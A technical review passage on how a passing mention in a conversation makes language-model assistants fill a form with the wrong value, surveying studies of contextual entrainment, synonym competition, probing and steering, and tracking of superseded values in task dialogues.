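A margin loss matters to a user only if the answer changes. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, let models answer freely and counted the right answers. For example, they preceded a question about which country Tokyo is in with either a true sentence about another city ("Paris is part of France.") or a false one about the same city ("Tokyo is part of France."). They also put the model's own earlier answer before the question. The table gives the percentage of right answers from base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and from the instruction-tuned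 versions.

| Model | No context | True sentence, other subject | False sentence, same subject | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 | 53.2 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 | 82.8 |

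The column for true sentences is closest to the booking chat, where the sister did fly business. Among the tuned models, the kind an assistant would use, the true sentence lowers Gemma's and Llama's scores by 6 to 7 points and doesn't change Mistral's. The false sentence lowers scores more, but part of that drop may come from models accepting what the user has just told them.

Some of these losses occurred for reasons other than the model repeating the mentioned value. Liu and Chu scored answers by checking whether they contained the expected text, and they didn't include an unrelated sentence of similar length as a control. In the last column, the tuned Gemma lost 28 points when the added text was its own earlier answer. That answer was usually right, so competition from a wrong value can't explain most of the loss. The model may, for example, have commented on the added sentence instead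 of repeating the answer.

The result for the base version of Gemma is also odd, because a true sentence about Paris lowered its accuracy far more than a false one about Tokyo. Base models continue text and don't always answer questions, so Gemma may have written more sentences like the one it was given. The figures also vary between measurements. When Liu and Chu tested the base Llama again as the starting point for another experiment, the true sentence lowered its accuracy from 80.1% to 60.5%, a loss of about 20 points compared with 35 in the earlier test.

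### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning made all three models less susceptible to both kinds of sentence. For Llama, it cut the loss caused by the true sentence from about 35 points to 6. The logits Niu and colleagues report for the same pair of models show the same pattern. A related fact lowers the margin by 3.33 in the base Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.55 in the tuned version.

Tuning does not help in every case. A random word has a slightly larger effect on the tuned Llama than on the base version, 5.30 against 5.17. Liu and Chu also tested opinion questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, by placing a statement of opinion about a different question before each one. The tuned Llama and Mistral models gave their original answers more consistently than their base versions did, but tuned Gemma did so less consistently than its base version.

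In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found that training after the base stage can make a model more sensitive to meaningless text. They put random-letter nonsense words in front of multiple-choice questions and looked at the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most. Accuracy on those questions fell by an average of 14 points for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 21 for the post-trained version. For Gemma-4-12B, the falls were 25 and 41 points. The nonsense contains no competing answer, so this is a general disturbance rather than the pull of a particular word. Instruction tuning seems to help models ignore a sentence that answers a different question, but not to make them steadier when the added text is meaningless.

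### Why the papers seem to disagree about size

Liu and Chu conclude that entrainment falls as models grow, while Kukreja and colleagues conclude that it falls for some contexts and rises for others. Both papers report a fall for true statements about another subject. Liu and Chu tested statements but no random words, so they could not have seen the rise that Kukreja and colleagues found with words like "Telescope".

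The two studies differ on false statements about the subject of the query. Kukreja and colleagues found that the shift in the largest Cerebras model they tested was a quarter of that in the smallest, whereas Liu and Chu found a slight rise with size. But Kukreja and colleagues scored one word, such as "Munich", at the start of the answer. Liu and Chu scored the whole sentence "Tokyo is part of France" as a possible reply, averaging the change in log-probability over its tokens. Most of those tokens also appear in the right answer. A larger model could become more likely to repeat "Tokyo is part of" and less likely to finish with "France", and the average might still rise.

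Also, if a larger model gives the false sentence a lower probability without context, that probability has more room to rise. Neither paper tests these explanations, and the papers have no models in common. Liu and Chu compared models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families.

In other cases, the whole-sentence measure falls slightly as models get larger. For a repeated statement of opinion, the average gain per token is 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter version, a drop of 14% for a model over 50 times as large.

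Niu and colleagues found that false statements, which they call "counterfactual", have a stronger effect than true ones. The false statements are about a different subject from the query, so this finding doesn't contradict either paper on model size. For the booking error, the relevant results are those for true statements about another subject. These results are mixed on size, since the loss shrinks as models get larger within the Cerebras family but not across the models Niu and colleagues tested.

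### Repeated words in free text

A model has many more words to choose from when it writes a sentence than when it fills in a field. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) studied sentence writing in seven base models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families. Each model received a sentence followed by the beginning of another, such as "The student sent the", and wrote the rest. The first sentence often described someone giving something, either as "gave the man the book" or as "gave the book to the man".

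The models tended to reuse the construction they had just seen, and completions that did so also repeated more words from the earlier sentence. Pucci and colleagues measured this repetition with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases two texts share. In Qwen3-8B, completions scored 4.6 on average with a different construction and 7.1 with the same one. When the new sentence also began with a person from the earlier one, the scores were 5.5 with a different construction and 12.2 with the same one.

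This suggests that a word mentioned in a remark may have more influence on an answer that has the same form as the remark. For example, an assistant that writes "I've booked you in business" after reading "I booked my sister in business" reuses both a sentence pattern and a word. But the evidence is indirect, because all the completions compared follow an opening sentence, so the comparison doesn't show how often the same words would have appeared without one. Repeating the construction may lead a model to repeat words, or repeating words may lead it to repeat the construction, and Pucci and colleagues don't claim to know which.

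### The strongest models of late 2026

No published test appears to have compared how the strongest models of late 2026 answer with a passing mention, with an unrelated sentence, and with neither. All the margins above come from small open models, and there is no sound way to convert them into an error rate for a current commercial assistant.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment on conformity. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. The experiment used ten sentences with a missing word, such as one about the "___ destruction of the rainforest". Each model first filled in the blank 100 times to show which words it favoured. It then chose from four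 listed words 100 times on its own, and 100 times after reading that other participants had all chosen a word it favoured less.

A single participant's choice of a word the model had sometimes written itself raised that word's share of the model's answers by 22 percentage points on average. When ten participants chose the word, its share rose by 49 points on average, ranging from 33 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With ten participants, the increase was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its most common answer, and zero for a word with a very different meaning.

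All four words were on the list in both versions, so the increase did not come from seeing the word for the first time. It may not come from repetition either, because the prompt presents the word as other people's answer to the same question, and a model may choose it for that reason. In the earlier example, the user's sister did not recommend business class as the cheapest seat. The sentences also have several acceptable answers, which makes a model's choice easier to change than with "the cheapest seat". Still, the pattern resembles the one in the small models, where a mentioned word is most likely to become the answer if it was already plausible before the mention.

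Zhang, Koyejo and Yang tested somewhat older commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each question. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of four question sets. Accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by more. After a correction for chance variation, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of each set fell by an average of 4 to 12 points. As few as ten tokens of nonsense had some effect.

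Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning on a set of difficult exam questions, the fall in the worst-affected tenth shrank from 20 points to 6. For GPT-5.4, a low level of reasoning was a large improvement over none, but raising the level from medium to high did not reduce the worst falls further.

The affected questions also differed from model to model. On the exam questions, the changes in one model were on average uncorrelated with those in another. The requests that go wrong in one assistant therefore tell us little about which will go wrong in its replacement, so the test needs to be repeated whenever the model changes.

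## Telling a wrong mapping from a right mapping that loses to a word

Rerunning the request without the remark about the sister can show that the remark caused the error, but not whether the mapping was wrong or the word "business" displaced the value from a correct mapping.

### Four questions to ask the model

To help find the faulty step, the tester asks the model that made the error four questions, keeping the standing instructions and the description of the form the same.

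1. What kind of information belongs in the cabin field?
2. Which values does the field accept?
3. In a fresh session, which value does "Book me the cheapest seat on Friday" call for?
4. At the end of the full conversation, which value does that request call for?

Each question needs its own copy of the chat and several runs. If questions 2 and 3 shared a chat, the word "economy" in the answer to question 2 would raise that word's score in question 3.

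| Category | Values | Fresh session | Full history | Likely fault in the booking example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | | | | The model misunderstands the field and may enter "window" or "Friday". |
| Right | Wrong | | | The model expects a travel class but doesn't know the form's words for one. It may enter "coach". |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The mapping fails without the remark. The model may choose "premium" whether or not anyone mentions the sister. |
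| Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Something in the conversation changes the answer. |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | The model maps the phrase correctly when asked, even after the remark, and goes wrong when it fills in the form. |

When the model fails in the fresh session but succeeds with the full history, the conversation contains something the request needs, such as an earlier statement that the user's employer pays only for economy.

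The fourth row is the most likely result for the booking error and the hardest to interpret. To answer question 4, the model has to choose a word, and "business" may outscore "economy" there just as it did in the form. A question that neither word answers is less exposed to this, for example whether the user cares more about price or comfort. If the model answers "comfort", the remark has probably changed how it reads the request. (Work on values that change during a conversation divides errors in a related way, into failures of structure, binding and deployment.)

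With access to the logits, a tester can separate some of these faults without asking anything. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, define two differences:

gate gap = highest logit of any accepted value − highest logit of any other token

value gap = logit of the right value − highest logit of any other accepted value

If the gate gap is negative, the model writes something the form doesn't accept, such as "coach". If the gate gap is positive and the value gap is negative, it writes an accepted but wrong value, such as "business". The value gap is the margin against the strongest rival, whether or not anyone mentioned that rival.

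Karim and colleagues gave small open models prompts that set one key to "apple" and another to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for the first key's value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right 11% of the time, and 65% of its errors were other accepted values. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell more slowly as filler was added. With 2,048 tokens it was right 39% of the time, and 98% of its errors were accepted values. So when these models were wrong, they mostly gave the right sort of word but the wrong value.

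### The right category with the wrong member

The largest study of this pattern used facts about the world. Asked for the original language of *A Secret*, Llama-3 8B correctly answers "French". When "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" comes before the question, it answers "Japanese". The answer is still a language, but the text about the car has changed which language the model gives, even though the word "Japanese" appears nowhere in the prompt.

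In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used about 27,600 queries covering 39 relations, such as a work's original language or a person's employer. They put each of roughly 3,900 sentences in front of each query, for a total of 106 million prompts. The table gives percentages for three base models.

| Model | Right without the sentence | Right with it | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
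| Llama-3 8B | 47.2 | 43.1 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2 | 35.3 | 48.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30.9 | 28.0 | 57.1 |

Accuracy falls by only 3 to 4 points because many of the changes in answers cancel out or don't affect it. In Llama-3, 11.5% of all answers went from right to wrong, 7.4% went from wrong to right, and about 19% went from one wrong answer to another. The added sentence turned about a quarter of the model's right answers into wrong ones.

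These rates don't show that the content of the sentence mattered, since any added text changes some answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at which answers rose after a particular sentence. They called an answer *context-based* if it was in the model's top three with the sentence but outside its top ten without it, and *query-based* if it was in both the top three with the sentence and the top ten without it. Llama-3's top answer was context-based for about a quarter of its prompts.

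They then annotated 500 context-based answers by hand. Of these, 84.4% belonged to the category the query called for, 81.6% used a recognisable feature of the added sentence, and 71.0% did both. The second criterion was fairly easy to meet, because a sentence about a person or a company nearly always suggests some country or language. Still, the model's answer to the same query changes with the added sentence. In one example, it gives the original language of *A Hunting Accident* as Italian after a sentence about the composer Amilcare Ponchielli and as Japanese after one about Toyota.

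If the two properties were independent, about 69% of the answers would have had both, close to the 71% observed. This is consistent with the query supplying the category and the sentence supplying the member, with little connection between the two steps.

The booking error differs in two ways. First, the word "business" is already in the remark, so the model can copy it instead of deriving it. Cheng and colleagues treat copying as a special case. In their example, after a sentence about someone whose mother tongue is French, the model gives French as the original language of *Puss in Boots*. They report that models often copy when the context contains a word of the right category. Second, "business" would probably be among the model's top ten values for a cabin field before anyone mentioned it, so it would be query-based under their definition. Their count of context-based answers therefore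 excludes wrong values that were plausible from the start, which are the ones a booking assistant is most likely to confuse with the right value.

Cheng and colleagues used the *logit lens* to see when the category and the member appear. This method applies the model's final readout to the state after each layer, as though the network ended there. In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, category words such as "languages" score highest in the earlier layers, and specific answers rise around the middle. When the added sentence wins, its answer overtakes the query's answer by about layer 24 on average.

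One of their examples shows a later reversal. The query asks for the original language of *Tow Truck Pluck*, a Dutch children's book, after a sentence about the Honda Civic. "Languages" leads until about layer 20, and "English" leads for most of the remaining layers. "Japanese" takes the lead only at the end of the last layer. "English" was also wrong, so the context can displace a model's answer even when that answer is not the right one.

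The added sentence barely affected the category. Cheng and colleagues found that the scores of the category words were nearly the same with and without it. This result inside the model corresponds to answering the first question correctly and the last one incorrectly.

They also traced where the information came from by adding noise to the words of the sentence or the query, then restoring one internal state at a time to see which states brought an answer back. Information from the query began reaching the final position at about layer 8, and information from the sentence at about layer 17. Both routes were active whichever answer the model gave, and the answer depended on which route was stronger.

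In the most direct test, an *attention knockout*, Cheng and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the added sentence at layers 17 and 24, so that it could draw only on the query. They used 1,000 prompts for which the top answer was context-based and a query-based answer was also in the top three. In Llama-3, 465 answers changed to a query-based one, for example from "Japanese" to "French", while 407 stayed context-based. The average probability of the context-based answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, and that of the query-based answer rose from 8.6% to 14.8%. Blocking two random layers had a smaller effect. Mistral changed to a query-based answer in 437 cases and Pythia in 470.

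A knockout adds nothing to the prompt, so an answer that returns must come from how the model processed the query. For close to half of these errors, this is good evidence that the model had worked out an answer from the query and that the other sentence outweighed it. It is weaker evidence that the answer was right, because "query-based" covers any answer in the model's top ten without the sentence, and Llama-3 gets fewer than half of the queries right on its own. The knockout also acts on whole layers, whereas Niu and colleagues looked for the individual attention heads behind entrainment.

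In smaller samples, Llama-3 70B gave a context-based top answer in 24% of prompts, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter version, and rewording the queries also had little effect. Cheng and colleagues tested no instruction-tuned models, which are often less susceptible to such sentences.

### When synonyms split the right answer

The right value can also lose because the model spreads its probability over several words for it. Suppose the model gives these invented probabilities for the cabin field after the remark about the sister:

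| Word | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| economy | .28 | economy |
| coach | .22 | economy |
| standard | .10 | economy |
| business | .33 | business |
| all other words | .07 | |

The three words for economy have a combined probability of .60, so the model gives the right meaning almost twice the probability of the wrong one. But the most probable individual word is "business". If the software always takes the most probable word, it will enter the wrong cabin every time. If it samples from only the accepted values, it will pick "business" 54% of the time and "economy" 46%.

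The margin of "economy" over "business" is ln(.28/.33) ≈ −0.16. Counting "economy" and its synonyms together raises the margin to ln(.60/.33) ≈ 0.60, so splitting the probability among synonyms lowers it by ln(.60/.28) ≈ 0.76.

A split like this makes a mention more likely to cause a wrong answer. Suppose that without the remark "business" had a probability of only .10 and the other words kept their proportions, so that "economy" had about .38. The remark then lowers the margin by about 1.5, an ordinary loss for a small open model. That is enough for "business" to beat "economy", though it wouldn't have beaten a single word holding all of the probability for the meaning. The mapping is right and the remark's pull is moderate, but the answer is wrong because that pull coincides with the split.

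*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the problem. In its example, GPT-3 chooses "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chooses "Canada" when the other option is written "U.S. of A." The model's information about North America hasn't changed, but "U.S. of A." is a rare way to write the answer. The paper proposes dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:", which favours answers that the question makes much more likely than usual. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on one set of common-sense questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy science questions. The correction compensates for words that are rare in general. It wouldn't remove the boost that "business" gets from the sister's remark, because the generic lead-in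 doesn't contain the remark.

Later work gave a way to check whether synonyms could have caused an error. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that synonyms can't change the result when

1 − (total probability of the accepted answers) < P(top answer) − P(second answer)

If the top answer has probability .55 and the second has .35, only .10 remains for all other words. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second answer, that answer would reach only .45. In the invented cabin field, "economy" and "business" together have .61, which leaves .39 for other words (if none of them is an accepted value). The gap between the two is only .05, so synonyms could have decided the result, and in this case they did.

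Listing the accepted values in the prompt nearly removes the problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included lettered options and one worked example, and the answer was a letter, almost all of the probability went to the accepted answers. But listing the options didn't always improve accuracy. GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which are not instruction-tuned, were most accurate without the options, while the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 were more accurate with them. Current assistants are instruction-tuned, so a list in the form's description should help them more often than it hurts.

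In one of their measurements, on a broad set of exam questions, showing the options without the question raised the average probability of the listed answers from 0 to 67%, but accuracy stayed near chance. Adding the question then raised that probability by only 3 points and accuracy by 12. The models used the list mostly to identify the available words, and the question helped them choose among them. A model can therefore pass question 2 of the four perfectly and still fail question 3.

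Adding up the probabilities of synonyms also requires deciding which words count as synonyms. In an example from Dixon (2026), *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, a model assigns "urgent review" .45 and "immediate escalation" .15 for a patient record. A rewording changes these to .20 and .40, so the favoured phrase changes but the total for the urgent meaning stays at .60. Dixon requires researchers to decide on such groupings before they look at the results. In the booking example, counting "standard" as a synonym for "economy" is debatable, because some airlines use it for a type of fare. Without it, economy's total falls to .50, which is still higher than the figure for "business", but in a closer case the grouping could change which meaning has the higher total.

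### Did the model know the mapping?

If a model answers "economy" in a fresh session and "business" after the remark, the first answer shows only that it can map the phrase correctly under easier conditions. The fresh session is a different task, so success there doesn't show that the model also found the right value in the conversation before giving the wrong one.

Asking a model what the phrase means is even further from the original task. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models were right 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing an example, 40% of those that involved editing one, and about 27% of yes-or-no judgements,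 where guessing would get 50% wrong. For instance, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date. Writing to a rhyme scheme is also harder than describing one, so some failures may come more from that difficulty than from a gap in understanding. Mapping "the cheapest seat" to economy takes only one step. Still, the third question should use the actual booking request, with the form in place, because a correct definition of "cheapest seat" is poor evidence that the model will apply it.

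Reading the model's internal state avoids changing the task. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models prompts containing eight name-task pairs, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one name. They trained a linear probe to read the right task from the model's internal state, then applied it to new prompts that the model got wrong. Across the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe's accuracy was on average about 20 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight tasks. Accuracy ranged from 8% in the smallest Pythia model tested to 65% in OPT-1.3B, with a median of 29%, so in most models the probe also failed on most of the prompts that the model got wrong.

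A probe might succeed just by detecting which words are in the prompt. Ravulapalli and colleagues checked this by keeping the eight pairs the same and asking about a different name. The probe's answer usually changed with the name, so it was using information specific to the query. Karim and colleagues found a stronger signal in Qwen2.5-3B, where a probe on the last layer recovered the right value in 74% of wrong-value errors, compared with about 2% by chance. With twice as much filler, the figure fell to 39%.

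Information that a probe can read from a model's internal state may play no part in the answer. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a language model predicted sequences of symbols produced by a hidden process. For two kinds of sequence, researchers could easily read simple statistics from its internal state about which symbol tends to follow which. Changing that information shifted the output for one kind and had essentially no effect for the other. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that a model's own readout may use a different direction from the probe's, in which case the information is available but doesn't reach the answer.

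A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer, either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in which internal vectors steered the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, even though none of three decoding methods could read the answer.

A probe can also be right more often than the model's final answer even when no information about the right value is lost between the internal state and the scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample, adapted here to the cabin field. Suppose "business" always has a logit of 0, while "economy" has −1 when the user wants economy and −2 when the user wants business. The model writes "business" every time, and a probe on its internal state could be right every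 time. The score of "economy" also shows which cabin the user wants, but it doesn't rise enough to beat "business" when the user wants economy.

They tested whether Pythia-1.4B loses information between its final state and the candidates' scores by training a decoder on each. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the final-state decoder was right 14% of the time and the score decoder 18%, and a more sensitive measure showed no clear difference. The test was small, with only 20 training examples for each possible answer. The results don't support the idea that the right answer is present inside the model and lost at the last step. For the booking error, it would help to check how the score of "economy" responds to the request before concluding that the request had no effect.

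The usual reply to these objections is to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes with it. Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the internal state away from the word the model was about to give and towards the one the probe had read. They did not give the procedure the right answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average, and from 32% to 75% in Pythia-1.4B. The push corrected between 10% and 67% of each model's errors, compared with 2% to 18% for a random push of the same size. It also made wrong between 3% and 36% of the answers that had been right.

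This makes the probe's reading meaningful, but a push can also supply an answer that the model lacked. Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the experiment on an early training version of Pythia-1.4B. Pushing towards the right answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's reading repaired 56. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so in at least 183 cases the successful push pointed to an answer that the probe had not found. Those repairs are weak evidence that the model already had the right answer.

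Other attempts at repair have mostly failed. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to spot emergencies in 400 patient messages. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards. A probe on its internal states scored .98 at separating hazards from harmless cases, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of their four repair methods corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 that it had caught.

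Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that it fails to use. But the probe may have succeeded partly by detecting where the messages came from. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that only told the two sources apart would score about .83. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar failure with factual errors. Steering along directions that detect an error corrected none of the errors, and the paper suggests that such directions accompany the error without causing it.

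Failed steering doesn't show whether the mapping is wrong or is right but loses to a word, since the researchers may have steered in the wrong place or the wrong direction. The knockout by Cheng and colleagues is easier to interpret than either kind of steering, because it removes a competing influence without adding any information about the answer. But it requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial assistants don't have.

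A tester who has only the logits can also change the query. Suppose the form accepts only economy, premium and business, as in the earlier logit example. The tester compares "the cheapest seat" with "the most expensive seat", each with and without the remark about the sister. The table shows the logit margin of "economy" over "business" for two possible results, again with invented numbers.

| Request | Without the remark | With it, result A | With it, result B |
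|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest seat | 3.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Most expensive seat | −4.0 | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| Difference | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 |

In both results the assistant enters "business" for the cheapest seat. In result A, the remark moves both margins by the same amount, and the wording of the request matters as much as it did before. We should see this pattern if the mapping is right but loses to a word. In result B, the remark moves only the margin for the cheapest seat, so it may have changed how the model maps that phrase.

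Result B is the less certain of the two, because "business" already scores high for the most expensive seat and its score may have little room to rise. It can help to add a third request whose right answer is "premium", such as "the seat one step above the cheapest". If the remark also raises "business" relative to "premium" there, the more likely explanation is that it raises "business" whatever the request.

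## Values that change during a conversation

Suppose the user in the invented booking chat first asks for a business seat, then two messages later writes, "Actually, make it the cheapest seat." The assistant still enters "business". That was the right value when she said it, unlike in the remark about her sister. Her later message made it a *superseded value*, one that a newer value has replaced. The basic test still works, but the tester now compares the original chat with a rerun in which the user asks for the cheapest seat from the start.

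Traditional booking software guards against this error by keeping a separate record, called the *belief state*, which lists each field it needs to fill, such as destination, date or cabin, with its current value. Each field is called a *slot*. When a user switches from business to economy, the software overwrites the cabin value and searches with the new list. A language model that works directly from the conversation has no such list. After the switch, its context contains both requests, and it has to infer which one applies each time it acts.

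### Where the model keeps a value

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) looked for something like a belief state inside eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. They used task dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which people look for things such as hotels, restaurants and attractions, and from Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), which covers 45 services.

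In the MultiWOZ tests, the model has to write a database query such as "domain: restaurant; area: centre; food: italian". Dokme and Heck trained linear readouts on the model's internal state at the last position before it starts writing. The readouts identified fairly well which slots the user had constrained, with F1 scores of .752 to .808. (F1 combines the share of reported slots that are correct with the share of real ones that the readout finds, and 1 is perfect.) The domain, such as restaurants or hotels, was easier to read, at .926 to .976.

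The values themselves were much harder to find just before the query. In 3,255 cases where the user had stated a value exactly three turns earlier, a readout on the user's own words identified the value with an accuracy of .961 to .993, but a readout just before the query reached only .182 to .313. The high accuracy is expected, since the model computes that state from the word itself and later text can't alter it. The low accuracy is more informative because the architecture allows a model to gather the current values at the point where it acts.

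When Dokme and Heck added text that named the slot, such as "domain: restaurant; food:", and read the model's state at the end of it, the accuracy of reading the value rose to between .618 and .942. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy reached .82 to .98 for values from short lists but stayed at .03 to .36 for names, times and booking counts. This suggests that a model fetches many values only when it reaches their slot. In the booking chat, "economy" and "business" may therefore not compete strongly until the model has written "cabin:".

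When a user changes their mind, both the old and the new value remain readable where they were mentioned. For 304 such changes in SGD, readouts chose between the two values, so guessing would score .5. They identified the old value at its mention with an accuracy of .868 to .898 and the new value at its mention with .885 to .941. A readout taken just before the model acts identified the current value with an accuracy of .477 to .576, which is close to chance.

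The models did better than this last readout. A separate test used pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue about which one applied. The 70-billion-parameter Llama chose the correct value in both dialogues for 72% of the pairs. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen did so for 3%, mostly because it chose the same value whatever the cue. The larger model must have had some information about which value was current, even though linear readouts could not find it, nor could more flexible readouts tested on four smaller models.

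To check that the models use the values stored at the mentions, Dokme and Heck blocked all later positions from attending to the words where the user had stated a value. The share of correct values, which had been between .473 and .605, fell to between .202 and .239. Blocking other stretches of text of the same length changed the share by less than .01. Dokme and Heck also replaced the internal state at the mention with the state for a different value. The models then wrote the substituted value 58% to 67% of the time, compared with 9% to 12% before the replacement.

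### How strongly an old value still counts

The next experiment kept the mention of the old value fixed and changed only whether that value still applied. In each of 214 pairs of short dialogues, the user asks for one value, such as a cheap restaurant, and later proposes another, such as an expensive one. The user's last message confirms the change in one version, and in the other it tells the assistant to ignore the change and keep the first value. The word "cheap" has the same position and surroundings in both versions.

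Dokme and Heck hid the mention of the first value from all later positions and measured the change in the log-probability of the first value minus that of the second. Averaged over the eight models, this difference fell by 14.66 when the first value was current and by 6.31 when it was superseded. Hiding a random stretch of equal length had almost no effect.

After the user changes her mind, the old value is the mentioned value and the new one is the right value. The 6.31 is therefore a margin loss, which divides the odds in favour of the right value by about 550. It is nearly twice 3.33, the largest average loss that Niu and colleagues found for a related fact. The comparison is rough because Niu and colleagues added a sentence to the context, whereas Dokme and Heck hid words but left them in it.

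Contextual entrainment predicts that hiding the only occurrence of "cheap" should lower its score whatever the reason for mentioning it, so the 6.31 doesn't mean that the models still treat the old request as valid. Dokme and Heck therefore base their conclusion on the difference between 14.66 and 6.31. All eight models gave a superseded value some weight, but less than a current one.

They also studied what happens after a value changes in natural dialogues. They hid the original mention of the old value and, separately, the original mention of the new one, then compared how much support each value lost. The table's last three columns give the loss for the new value minus the loss for the old one, so a positive number means the model relies more on the new mention.

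| Model | Mention hidden while current | Mention hidden once superseded | Reliance on new over old, at the change | One turn later | Four turns later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | −19.0 | −6.6 | +16.6 | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −20.7 | −4.6 | +19.2 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama 8B | −10.5 | −5.2 | +8.6 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Llama 70B | −12.9 | −5.3 | +9.3 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −14.1 | −7.2 | +14.3 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
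| Mistral 24B | −9.0 | −6.3 | +9.1 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| OLMo 7B | −19.0 | −11.0 | +8.4 | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| OLMo 32B | −12.1 | −4.4 | +8.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Right after the change, every model relies much more on the new mention than on the old one. One turn later, most of that difference is gone. After four turns, four models show no clear difference, while Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and both OLMo models rely more on the old mention. At that point, hiding the old mention still lowers the old value's support by 4.73 to 11.59.

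These numbers don't show that the models return to the old value. Later repetitions of either value stay visible, so hiding the first mention of the new value removes less if the assistant has since confirmed it. The number of dialogues also falls from 727 at the change to 334 four turns later, so the columns describe partly different conversations. Still, a tester should put a few unrelated turns between the change and the form, because the new mention has its greatest advantage right after the change.

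### Three failure profiles

Dokme and Heck then let the models talk to a simulated user and collected the constraints that were missing from their queries. For example, the user has asked for a cheap hotel and the query gives no price range. They took two measurements for each missing constraint:

1. The slot readout gives a probability that the slot is active. They counted .70 or more as active and .30 or less as inactive.
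2. They wrote the slot's name for the model and compared the log-probability of the right value with that of its strongest competitor. The competitors included superseded values and other likely values from the database.

The two measurements together determine the profile. In a test of whether the profiles predict anything, the model received its unfinished query with only the name of the missing slot added, and then wrote the value. The last two columns give the share of cases in which it wrote the right one.

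| Profile | Slot readout | Values after the slot name | Cases in Qwen 7B | Repaired, Qwen 7B | Repaired, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inactive | Not considered | 230 | .478 | .125 |
| Binding | Active | A competitor leads | 38 | .132 | .036 |
| Deployment | Active | The right value is not behind | 197 | .934 | .486 |
| Ambiguous | In between, or active with an unclear margin | Unclear | 222 | .554 | .133 |

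When a salient word displaces the right value, the error fits the binding profile. For example, the model represents that the cabin class matters but ranks "business" above "economy" when filling the slot. Giving the model the slot's name rarely helps, because it responds to the name with the wrong value.

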